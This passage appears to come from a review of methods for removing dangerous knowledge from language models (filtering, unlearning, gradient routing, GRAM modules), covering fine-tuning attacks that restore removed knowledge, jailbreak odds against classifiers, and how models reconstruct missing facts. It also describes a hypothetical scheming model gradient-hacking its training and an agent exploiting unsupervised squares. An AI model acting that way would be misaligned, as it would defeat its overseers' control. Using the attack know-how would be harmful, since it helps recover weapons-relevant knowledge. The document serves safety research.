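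Some of that robustness may come from the masked model being weaker overall. It was slightly worse on general subjects than the filtered models, and a worse model might learn anything more slowly. As a control, Shilov and colleagues took filtered models from earlier in training, when they were about as good on general subjects as the masked model, and fine-tuned those on biology too. In this comparison, the masked model recovered some biology faster than the weakly filtered model at first, then matched it. Its loss on biology stayed above that of the strictly filtered model for about the first 100 steps, compared with 150 in the main test. Shilov and colleagues conclude that a weaker model cannot explain all of the robustness, but they accept that part of the biology had been removed only superficially.

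These models are too small to answer questions about weapons, so loss is the only measure available. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and note that 4% of the training data is probably much more than any dangerous subject would make up. The results don't show how well training would confine knowledge of a subject to the reserved region if that subject made up only one document in ten thousand.

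They also examined the model before deletion, because a developer might want to keep that version for approved users. With the settings that removed the most knowledge, it knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, presumably because such a small region had to learn the whole subject almost alone. The balance improved when they reserved 256 neurons and let marked text also update the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and the weights through which neurons write to the stream. The full model then lost only 30% on the measure above, and deletion raised the loss to 88%, compared with 95% for filtering.

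### Is routing better than filtering?

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives three reasons to prefer routing. First, it works better when labels are imperfect. Second, one training run can produce models with many different sets of capabilities, because the developer can give each subject its own region of parameters and delete different regions for different customers. Third, the developer can study how dangerous knowledge affects the model's behaviour by gradually weakening a region and observing what changes.

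The evidence partly supports the argument about labels. In experiments on tree stories, Spanish and Wikipedia biology, routing removed more than filtering whenever labels were incomplete. The essay adds that the reserved region must be large enough to hold the dangerous facts, or the model will store some of them elsewhere. Its claim that a sufficiently capable model would learn dangerous facts from supposedly safe text under filtering is so far a conjecture, and Rathi and Radford's results were evidence against it at the model sizes they tested.

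There is much less evidence that gradient routing can help monitor when a model uses dangerous knowledge. The essay suggests that a developer could remove a model's knowledge of how it is tested and see whether it then performs differently. Its only demonstration is the California dimension, which showed that changing one region of a model changes what the model writes about. Detecting a model that deliberately underperforms is far harder.

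One reader replied that leading developers would decide mainly on performance, where filtering does better. In the 2024 experiments, removing knowledge by routing also reduced the model's general ability, but removing it by filtering did not. The reader granted that the difference was modest and the model tiny. They thought the real advantage of routing was practical, since marking part of the dangerous text is much easier than finding all of it. Another early reader doubted that such methods could ever cost less than ten times as much as ordinary training.

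Shilov and colleagues' 5% or 6% makes the tenfold figure look far too pessimistic, at least for small models, but it doesn't remove the objection. In the Wikipedia test, the gap between masking and the filters on general subjects was 15 or 20 percentage points of computation, and a company would notice a gap that large in its most expensive training run. Part of the gap would probably shrink with a rarer subject, because a filter that discards less text frees less computation for other things.

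The same reader also noted that filtered models had passed demanding relearning tests, while routed models had not been tested this way. Selective Gradient Masking has since been tested and did as well as strict filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters for up to 10,000 steps, while the masked model had 254 million parameters and relearned the removed knowledge after 350 steps. The tests differ in too many ways to compare these numbers, and no routed model has yet been attacked at the scale O'Brien and colleagues used.

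Another objection is that a model with aims of its own might notice the routing and use it to influence its own training, which is called *gradient hacking*. The essay recommends that people who write dangerous documents add a standard marker for each subject, so that developers can route the text easily. A reader imagined a scheming region of the network that recognises these markers and so can tell when training will update it. On other text, it could cause errors that the rest of the network would learn to correct, choosing them so that the corrections serve its aims.

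No experiment has shown anything like this, and it would take a model with a detailed understanding of its own training. The developer can also make it harder. Labels can be kept out of the text, as Wikipedia's topic labels were, although a capable model could still guess them from the subject. Selective Gradient Masking also switches off the reserved parameters while the model trains on text confidently labeled harmless, so they don't influence what the other parameters learn from that text. They remain active on uncertain text, which made up about 90% of the non-biology articles in the Wikipedia experiment.

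The inventors tested a mild version of the worry with an agent that could see when it was being supervised. It moved around a five-by-five grid with two kinds of target, one wanted and one unwanted, and the supervisor could tell which kind it had reached only on some squares. Ordinary training with rewards and penalties taught the agent to avoid the unwanted target on supervised squares and head for it elsewhere. Gradient routing instead sent updates from supervised targets to separate parts of the network, one for each kind. When the inventors then used only the part for the wanted target, the agent sought that target on unsupervised squares too. With supervision on 5% of squares, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision. This agent could exploit gaps in supervision but could not plan around its training, so the result is only weak evidence about a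 model that could.

One reader worried that the rest of the network might still learn the unwanted behaviour. On unmarked text, gradients pass back through the reserved region to the layers before it, and those layers might learn to supply what the region needs. The reader put the chance of this happening to a significant degree at about 63%, then realised that the experiments had already been done. Leakage, which measures how much of this happens, was small for Spanish. It is still unknown whether it stays small for a subject like virology, where the useful and dangerous facts draw on the same biology.

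This kind of overlap is also a problem for filtering. The inventors of gradient routing trained a small network to compress and redraw handwritten digits. When they trained it only on the digits 5 to 9, it could redraw 0 to 4 just as accurately, because the strokes are much the same. Routing the two groups to different halves of the compressed code, with a strong penalty that kept the code sparse, raised the error on 0 to 4 to about four times that on 5 to 9. Filtering with the same kind of penalty raised it to two and a half times, so much of the separation under either method came from the penalty. The penalty had to be tuned carefully, and when the inventors used similar methods on photographs, the network became less accurate at recognising them.

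## Removable modules: one training run, many versions of a model

Shilov and colleagues reserved one region of the network for one subject. To control several subjects separately, a developer needs a region for each one, and the model has to work no matter which regions the developer deletes. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) is a method for training such a model in a single run. Roland and colleagues developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

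### How the modules learn

GRAM keeps the MLP in each block of the transformer as the *core* MLP and adds a much smaller one, called a module, for every subject the developer wants to control. All the MLPs in a block read the same activations h, and the block adds up the outputs of those that are switched on:

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on the text determines which modules are on. GRAM has no router, unlike a mixture of experts. After training, the developer keeps the modules for the permitted subjects and deletes the others, so four modules give 16 capability profiles.

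| Training batch | Active in the prediction | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text, most of the time | Core | Core |
| General text, occasionally | Core and one module chosen at random | Core and that module |
| Text on a controlled subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the core only sometimes |

The core parameters include everything the modules share, such as the attention heads and embeddings. The core and each module have separate optimisers, which turn gradients into parameter updates. The usual optimiser, AdamW, carries over momentum from earlier batches, so it would keep changing parameters even when the current batch gives them no gradient. With separate optimisers, the training program can skip updating the core.

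*Core robustness*, one of the three settings that control the procedure, is the probability that a random module is on while the model trains on general text. Roland and colleagues varied it in a small model trained on children's stories. When it was zero, the model did well on general stories with every module deleted but noticeably worse with one attached, because the modules had never processed general text. When it was one, the core came to depend on having a module attached, so it did much worse after they were all deleted. Values in between avoided both problems.

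*Auxiliary spread* is the probability that text on a controlled subject also updates the core. Raising it lets the core share what it learns across subjects, which improves the model when the module is on but leaves more of the subject behind when the module is removed. The third setting, the *auxiliary factor*, determines how often training draws on each controlled subject relative to its share of the data.

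In the main experiment on dual-use subjects, the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so about half of the batches of virology text also updated the general parameters. Deleting the virology module cannot remove what the general parameters learned from those batches, and the method relies partly on absorption to keep that amount small. Anthropic's post on the research gives a simpler account, in which the general parameters are frozen and only the virology module learns from virology text.

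### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure everything by a *compute ratio*, which converts a loss into an amount of training. They train a baseline model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve to those losses,

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers. Running the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss. The compute ratio of another model is

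L⁻¹(the model's loss) / L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss)

Suppose A is 10, α is 0.1 and s₀ is 0, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, reaching a final loss of 3.98. The baseline's loss after 5,000 steps was 4.27, so a model with that loss has a compute ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the fully trained baseline, and a ratio above 1 means it does better.

Halving the compute ratio in this example raises the loss by only 0.29, so the model typically gives the correct token about three-quarters of the probability the baseline does. Because loss falls more slowly as training continues, a low compute ratio can correspond to a modest difference in prediction. Shilov and colleagues' measure is roughly one minus the compute ratio, so their 99% removal on Wikipedia biology would be a compute ratio of about 0.01.

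The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics, with a module for each of four topics. With every module deleted except the one for stories about aliens, the 26-million-parameter GRAM model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, meaning it predicted them as well as the baseline did after 61% of its training. A model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.65.

Neither score is near zero, because the model learns most of the English it needs for deadline stories from the other stories. How far the score can fall depends on how distinctive the topic is. Without the module for the topic, the model scored about 0.69 on stories about aliens but 0.90 on stories set in past eras, and filtering gave almost the same scores. A compute ratio on a forgotten subject is therefore informative only when compared with a filtered model's ratio.

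The change is clearer in the samples. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound. With the alien module on, he finds a small glowing alien in his yard. With it off, he finds tiny robots working in the fields, and the story is just as fluent.

Roland and colleagues also increased the number of topics with their own module from four to 20, keeping the total amount of text on those topics the same. General performance stayed at about 0.88. Scores on forgotten topics rose from roughly 0.65 to 0.74, as each module had less text to learn from.

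### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used models of 800 million parameters and about 16 billion tokens of general text from educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens were split equally among four controlled subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. The general papers went through the same processing as the specialist ones, so that the model could not score better on virology merely by learning how papers are laid out.

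Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, which needed a separate model for each profile, and with two alternatives that take less compute. In one, the developer trains a single model on general text, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added parameters for each subject with a common technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The developer can attach or leave off each set. The other is unlearning with MaxEnt.

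They tested five profiles: general knowledge alone, and general knowledge with each of the four subjects. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on a small sample of text from the forgotten subjects. These are the average compute ratios Roland and colleagues report:

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects forgotten | Forgotten subjects after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
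| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt scored lowest on the forgotten subjects before the attack and by far the highest after it. Earlier tests found the same pattern of suppression in other unlearning methods. GRAM recovered only slightly more than the filtered models, as would be expected if the core had learned a little from the batches allowed to update it.

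GRAM did better than filtering on the subjects it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to learning that carries over between specialist subjects, since each filtered model saw at most one of them. GRAM also sampled each specialist subject three or four times as often as its share of the data would imply, which probably helped.

General ability, measured by compute ratio, was about three points lower than with filtering, a much smaller loss than in the Wikipedia test of Selective Gradient Masking. One likely reason is that the controlled subjects made up only 1% of the text here.

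Matching filtering is less impressive in this experiment than it sounds, because Roland and colleagues labelled the data by source. Papers from a biomedical repository counted as virology, and every web page counted as general text, even if it explained viruses. The filtered models had read those pages too. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.76 on cybersecurity and 0.65 on nuclear physics. It scored only 0.07 on Lisp, which Roland and colleagues had deliberately removed from the general code.

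If the score on each subject is about the same in every profile, the averages imply a virology score of about 0.7 when the virology module is off. A developer guarding against real misuse would also have to label the web pages, and this experiment does not show how well GRAM would work in that case.

It also does not show that GRAM is better than LoRA. An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues, which called the method a gradient-routed mixture of experts, reported 30% compute efficiency on forgotten subjects and claimed an advantage over LoRA in preserving abilities. The published paper reports 54% and describes GRAM and LoRA as comparable in the main test. LoRA is also simpler, because the general model trains in the ordinary way, without the specialist papers.

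### Several modules at once, and missing labels

GRAM's modules combined much better than LoRA's when Roland and colleagues switched on all four subjects together. GRAM's virology score fell from 0.99 with one module to 0.95 with four, and its general-text score fell from 0.96 to 0.90. With four sets of LoRA parameters attached, the virology score fell from 0.95 to 0.78 and the general-text score from 0.95 to 0.76. GRAM had never trained with more than one module on, and Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation of why its modules combine better.

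This result is the main support for the claim that one run yields 16 versions of a model. The tests covered six of them, with no modules on, each of the four modules on separately, and all four on together. The other ten, with two or three modules on, probably work too, since they lie between tested versions that do.

A developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1, because a block adds up the outputs of its MLPs. As Roland and colleagues raised this number for the virology module, the model's score on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while its score on general text stayed flat.

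One experiment tested imperfect labels on a 400-million-parameter model by hiding the labels of half the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM kept every module on for the unlabelled text and updated everything, as in the earlier routing experiments. On the forgotten subjects, GRAM scored 0.60 while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85, a difference that absorption probably explains.

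Fine-tuning attacks raised GRAM's score on forgotten subjects to 0.76, while filtering's stayed at 0.85, cutting GRAM's lead by about two-thirds. GRAM also needed a slightly smaller core and much smaller modules in this test. Labels were missing from half of the data, regardless of content, whereas a real classifier tends to fail on particular kinds of text, such as a technical passage inside a history article. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions still to study.

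### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Removal that worked only in small models would do little about dangerous knowledge in large ones, so Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the amount of training text with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, following the "Chinchilla" rule for using computation efficiently. Text on the four controlled subjects stayed at 1% of the general text.

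Here are the results for five of the sizes, all for the profile that keeps virology. The scores on forgotten subjects are averages over the other three subjects.

| Parameters | Forgotten, filtering | Forgotten, GRAM | After attack, filtering | After attack, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
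| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size and lowered performance on general text by one to three points. With both methods, larger models fell further behind their baselines on forgotten subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small baseline improves on any subject mostly by learning general language, which a filtered model also learns. A large baseline already knows the language and improves by learning the subject itself, which a filtered model cannot do.

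Although the ratios fall as models grow, Roland and colleagues acknowledge that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects than the smaller ones. Each ratio compares a model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines perform better. An attacker cares about what the model can do, so a 5-billion-parameter model with a ratio of 0.42 may be more useful to them than a 50-million-parameter model with a ratio of 0.70.

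The improvement under attack also comes partly from the design of the test, which gave the attacker about half a million tokens per subject regardless of model size. That was more than a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's original training data, but only about 0.2% for the largest model. Larger models might have recovered much more if the attacker's data had grown with model size.

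At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored 1.51 on virology, the subject it kept, far above its baseline. Roland and colleagues attribute this to how they grouped batches. Large models add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, this let gradients from general text leak into the modules and dilute what they learned about their subjects, so the researchers sampled specialist text three or four times as often to compensate.

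For the largest model, Roland and colleagues fixed the leak but left the extra specialist text in place. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, without the extra specialist text, the fix alone raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score on forgotten ones. The inconsistency therefore looks harmless, but the last point on the trend still comes from a slightly different method. They ran the two largest sizes only once each, and the scores on forgotten subjects barely fell between them.

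### Attack budgets compared

The tests of filtering, Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM all involved fine-tuning on the removed subject, but the attacker had very different amounts of text in each.

| Who ran the test | Size of model | Text on the removed subject | When the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million parameters | 0.5 million tokens, reused up to 200 times | When the loss stopped improving |
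| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 92 million tokens | When the model matched ordinary training |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 300 million tokens | After up to 10,000 steps |

Roland and colleagues' test is good for detecting suppression because the attacker has only half a million tokens of text, which can teach a model little about a subject. Training on that text raised the filtered models' scores only from 0.53 to 0.58, so when the MaxEnt model rose from 0.46 to 0.91, most of the gain must have come from knowledge it already had. But we can learn little from this test about a more determined attacker, who could get far more text. The 40 million tokens of virology papers in the training data, about 76 times what the attacker used, came from a public repository. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect even filtered models to recover partially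 with substantially more data or computation.

Shilov and colleagues kept training the model until it had caught up, so their test measures how much text full recovery takes. The amount was the same for the strictly filtered model. This result comes from a small model and an easily available subject, and an attacker seeking rarer knowledge might have trouble finding that much text.

O'Brien and colleagues' test is closest to the case that worries developers, because it used the largest model, hazardous biology and questions that test facts. They caution that attack configurations are difficult to compare, but they checked the reported details of ten earlier works on models of at least a billion parameters and found that their own attack used more examples and more steps than any of those. Nobody has yet run an attack of that size on a GRAM model.

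*DETER* (2026) offers a fairer way to compare defences, dividing the number of tokens an attacker needs to reach parity by the number needed for a filtered model. On that measure, Selective Gradient Masking would score 1 against the strict Wikipedia filter and RMU about 0.14. The score still depends on the attacker's skill. The paper notes that fine-tuning is weaker when the attacker uses a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining, so a careless attack can make any defence look strong.

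### How far GRAM is from use

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production Claude model and says it is not sure it ever will. Every experiment ended with pretraining, but a product would then go through post-training, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether that would strengthen or weaken the separation. If some post-training conversations touched on virology, the developer would presumably have to route those updates too, or the core would learn from them.

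Implementing the method in a production system would also take significant effort. The loss on virology text does not show whether someone could do something dangerous with a model whose virology module has been removed.

GRAM has drawn interest for open-weight models because a developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights. *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which developed GRAM, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the research as a promising way to make such models safer.

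### Modules without subject labels

GRAM needs the developer to choose the subjects before training starts. Two other approaches from 2026 let the groups emerge from the data.

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), a workshop paper, sorts the training data into clusters of similar meaning and divides the model's parameters into blocks. A small trained router decides which block gets the main update from each cluster, while the whole network still makes the predictions. To remove something later, the developer applies an existing unlearning method only to the block that holds it. This could help with a subject that nobody recognised as dangerous until after training.

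On TOFU and MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, the method produced about as much forgetting as existing unlearning methods and damaged the model's other abilities less. But its last step is still unlearning within a block that also holds other things, so there is no reason to assume that the knowledge would be harder to bring back.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a mixture-of-experts model at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Berkeley. The model has 14 billion parameters, about one billion of which are active for any token. A standard mixture-of-experts model selects experts separately for each token, and the experts often end up specialising in things like prepositions or punctuation. EMO's router instead averages its expert scores over a whole document to pick a shared pool, then selects eight experts from that pool for each token. Documents on similar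 subjects then tend to use similar pools, and groups of experts form around themes such as health or politics.

This makes it possible to run part of the model. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues kept only the 32 of 128 experts most relevant to each subject area. Accuracy fell from 42.8% to 41.4%, compared with a fall from 42.4% to 30.8% for a standard model with the same design.

They suggest, as future work, that a developer could also switch off the experts for a risky subject such as biomedicine instead of filtering the data. Their test shows that a quarter of the experts is enough to answer questions on a subject, but not that the other three-quarters are unable to. Zhu and colleagues recovered some forgotten knowledge from a mixture-of-experts model by forcing it to use experts its router had avoided. To test EMO as a safeguard, someone would have to delete the biomedical experts, measure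 what the remaining ones know, and then try to fine-tune the subject back into them.

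## What removing knowledge cannot prevent

Even if unlearning, filtering or routing worked so well that no test could distinguish the model from one trained without any text on a dangerous subject, the model could still read, reason about and learn from whatever its user gave it. It would also keep its permitted knowledge, some of which is useful for doing harm.

### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

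A language model can use information in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that it undermines unlearning as a way of controlling what a model does. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and x a forbidden question, an attacker looks for a context such that

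M̂(context + x) ≈ M(x)

Their example uses animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer forbade any discussion of tigers and deleted the concept perfectly, the model would still know what a cat is, and it would still know "big" and "striped" because it needs them to recognise zebras. A user could then describe a big, striped cat under another name, and the model could reason about tigers again. Deleting "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model could then no longer recognise zebras.

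The argument applies even to a model that never saw the forbidden text, which is the strictest standard of removal. But Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and they do not estimate how much context a model would need to learn a real subject. A working knowledge of virology would take far more than the one sentence that can define a tiger.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. An expert should be able to answer from memory, and a non-expert only with the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on dangerous text, mostly failed. No defence held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

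The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can answer simple questions about a text it is given, but not that it could turn fifty papers into a plan.

O'Brien and colleagues also offer the best reply to the objection, which is that a person can find harmful material with the same search tool, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for facts that someone could look up, but less so when the hard part is choosing the right papers and understanding them. Wallace and colleagues write that earlier work at OpenAI found that web browsing substantially improves models' results on tests of biological risk. That work doesn't settle the matter, because the relevant comparison is between a person with a model and a person with a search engine.

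Missing knowledge might also make a model worse at searching the web. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts find answers on the web more effectively than non-experts do, and suggest that the same may hold for language models. They knew of no direct test in large models. Such a test would give web access to one model that knows the subject and one that doesn't, then compare them on complex, realistic tasks. Without it, researchers can only guess how much removal helps when an agent can browse the web.

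A model's ability to learn from context can be an advantage when the developer hosts the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a library of dual-use documents for trusted users only. The company would have to check what other users paste into their prompts. Shumailov and colleagues think such checks are necessary but will miss things, partly because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. They add that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. These checks do not apply to someone running an open-weight model.

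### General knowledge that carries the dangerous ability

Much of what a person needs to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a developer filters only text about weapons from the training data, the model may still learn enough from general biology to be dangerous, but if the developer filters out general biology too, the model becomes useless to biologists.

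They suggest that gradient routing could, in principle, confine a narrower set of abilities and delete only those. In a footnote, they add that removing an ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge, and that routing "plausibly enables more efficient tradeoffs". If so, removing a given amount of dangerous ability always means losing some minimum amount of useful ability, which a better method can approach but not go below.

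In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, removing biology with their method did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as medicine than strict filtering did, but it still did some. Nobody can tell how much of that damage was avoidable, since much of medicine is biology.

Narrow topics may be the hardest to safeguard by removing knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains can build durable safeguards, but filtering out niche scientific topics does not. This would be expected if a model can reconstruct a niche topic from the field around it, although they do not establish the cause. They also leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive security work, because the two are so closely related.

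In some cases, the permitted and forbidden uses of a model require the same abilities. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger gives the example of a model that helps students with capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. The same model can help a criminal, and removing knowledge cannot stop the criminal without also stopping the student, because only their intentions differ. When a reader called this a problem of security and authentication, the reply was that a company can almost never tell from an account whether its owner is a student or a professional hacker.

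### Working out what is missing

A capable model might also reconstruct removed knowledge from what it still has. Roger sorts information by how hard it would be to reconstruct. He thinks virology and most facts about an AI system's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it, would be very hard to rediscover from scratch. Reasoning alone cannot supply experimental results or people's names.

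He expects that models could rediscover other things with enough thinking time, including known types of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies, jailbreaks, and the reasons a misaligned system might have for pretending to be well behaved. He would still remove these from most models, except those that work on security or alignment, provided that the developer does at least basic monitoring of the chain of thought. A model that has to work out a deception step by step is easier to catch than one that has memorised it. But this depends on the reasoning staying readable, and OpenAI has already reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

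A model can reconstruct some removed facts with very little reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six routes by which a model might reach a fact that unlearning has apparently removed, using the example that an apple is red. One route chains several facts together. Another applies a general rule to a particular case, as when a model knows that everything in a certain basket is red and that the apple is in the basket. A third rules out the alternatives, and a fourth uses another name for the same thing. Deleting a fact achieves little if the developer lets the model keep all the premises needed to infer it.

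Models can also piece facts together during training, without writing out any reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled one, and no training document revealed which city it was, but the distances together implied that City 50337 was Paris. The model could often say which country a labelled city was in and what people ate there, and it consistently beat a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. In other tasks, models inferred the bias of a coin from single flips and the definition of a function from input-output pairs.

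A filter that deletes every statement of a dangerous fact may therefore leave enough hints for a model to infer it. The experiment's conditions were favorable, though. It supplied about 5,000 consistent examples for each city, and GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris, so it only had to attach a new label to a familiar place. A model with no knowledge of virology would have to construct the concept as well. The inference was also unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions.

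The same study gives some reason to doubt that a prompt can always replace training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, it did worse than after fine-tuning on every task. They did not let it reason in writing, and they had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, so a current model allowed to reason in writing might do much better.

Larger models were better at this kind of inference. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on every task used to compare them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) taught models facts about fictitious chatbots, then tested whether they could tell which chatbot had produced a set of example replies. GPT-4o could do so for some behaviours, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it.

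Roger likewise expects models to be able to rediscover more as they improve. He thinks removal would help when AI systems first become both very dangerous and very useful, especially if they still resemble today's, but not against radically superintelligent ones. No experiment could currently test that judgement, but the trend in the inference results is consistent with it.

When Roland and colleagues presented GRAM in an online post, a reader asked whether it would still be useful once models can learn continually and re-derive missing knowledge. According to the reply, it would. If a user put huge amounts of virology in the prompt, for example, the developer of a closed model could notice and step in before the model gave dangerous instructions. The model would also need extra computation to read millions of tokens of virology, which a model with the knowledge already in its parameters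 would not need.

This answers the question about prompts but leaves out continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps updating its parameters. Virology learned that way would remain after the conversation ended, and without further precautions it would be stored in the general parameters, which the developer cannot delete. The developer would have to filter or route every later update as carefully as the original training data, and would have no control over updates run by a customer or someone holding the weights.

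### Skills and reinforcement learning

Many dangerous abilities are skills, which Deeb and Roger's retraining test does not cover well. Roger argues that developers could remove skills the way they remove facts, because skills rest on information. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing a recursive function, one that calls itself, requires knowing a pattern that he thinks current models could not invent. The best experimental support is GRAM's very low score on Lisp code with the Lisp module off, but that score measures how well the model predicts code, which is easier to test than whether it can write a working program.

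According to a reader of Roger's post, research on the inner workings of language models suggests that they store unrelated facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuit. Researchers have had some success in finding and editing the circuits for skills, but little in interpreting those for large collections of facts. If facts and skills are stored differently, a method's success at removing facts may be weak evidence that it can remove skills.

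A model can also acquire skills through practice. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task and needs no text that explains how to do it. Capture-the-flag challenges suit this training because each has a hidden string that proves success, which a program can check automatically. Success at biology tasks can seldom be checked so easily.

The closest evidence comes from Wallace and colleagues' attack on gpt-oss. They trained the model on biology questions with known answers and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have. The model's scores on many biology tests rose substantially during training, partly because it stopped refusing to answer and partly because it became more capable. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, despite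 training aimed at that weakness.

The attack on gpt-oss did not test whether reinforcement learning can restore a removed skill, because OpenAI had halved several biology datasets instead of removing them, and the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before the attack. A direct test would train a filtered model and an unfiltered one on the same rewarded tasks and measure how much training each needed to reach the same skill level.

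Wallace and colleagues note that training for harmless purposes, such as general science or cybersecurity skills, could increase dangerous ability as a side effect. A company that filtered hacking out of its pretraining data might accidentally restore some hacking ability by training the model intensively to write and debug software.

### Prediction loss and harmful tasks

Nearly all the evidence that gradient routing removes knowledge from language models comes from measuring how well the models predict text. Cloud et al., Shilov et al. and Roland et al. all reported loss or a figure derived from it. *DETER* also used loss to test a related method, which adds gradient ascent on the unwanted subject to pretraining on filtered data. With one-billion-parameter models, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss after this method as after filtering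 alone. The study also used practical tasks to test the knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

Average loss can hide whether a model has lost specific facts. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token passage carry the dangerous details. If removal raises the loss on each of those 20 by 4, the model gives each correct token about one fifty-fifth of its former probability, and the details are effectively gone, but the average loss rises by only 0.08. A model whose loss is 0.08 higher on every token has the same average and may still know all the details. Shilov and colleagues checked that the increase was spread across many tokens, but that cannot show which facts the model had lost.

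A modest rise in loss could also matter more than it seems. If a project has ten steps and a model's chance of getting each one right falls from 90% to 80%, its chance of getting all ten right falls from about 35% to 11%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the user cannot spot a mistake and try again. The second assumption often holds for a novice, but a knowledgeable attacker could often catch mistakes and retry.

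Multiple-choice tests are better evidence of how much a model could help a novice, but they are not enough. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the WMDP questions test knowledge of facts related to biological risk, and that real misuse may also require abilities such as interpreting images and using tools. Wallace and colleagues used more practical tests, including troubleshooting failed experiments and finding mistakes in protocols. Gpt-oss did very well on long written questions but had trouble debugging protocols, so a model can know many of the relevant facts and still give poor practical guidance. Removing those facts would lower its test scores but might have a much smaller effect on what a novice could achieve with its help.

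Measuring that effect requires a model good enough at the practical tasks that a loss of ability would be noticeable. Shilov and colleagues trained models far too small for this, and Roland and colleagues compared even their largest models only by how well they predicted text.

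## Removal compared with refusal training and monitoring

The argument for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, as opposed to leaving it there and guarding it, has three premises:

1. Refusals and monitors have to stop every attempt at misuse, but no prompt can elicit knowledge that the model does not have.
2. Developers can test for absence by fine-tuning the model, and this test does not depend on the model's cooperation.
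3. Removal still protects people when the weights are public or stolen.

If all of these are true, a model that lacks the knowledge is safer than one that has it behind safeguards. How true they are depends on the adversary and on whether the removal worked.

### The prompt-only user

Suppose each attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

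1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the final version of Anthropic's classifier system. If each attempt has a 1 in 198,000 chance of success, an attacker would have about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 50% chance in about 137,000. One success can be enough if it is a universal jailbreak that other people can copy.

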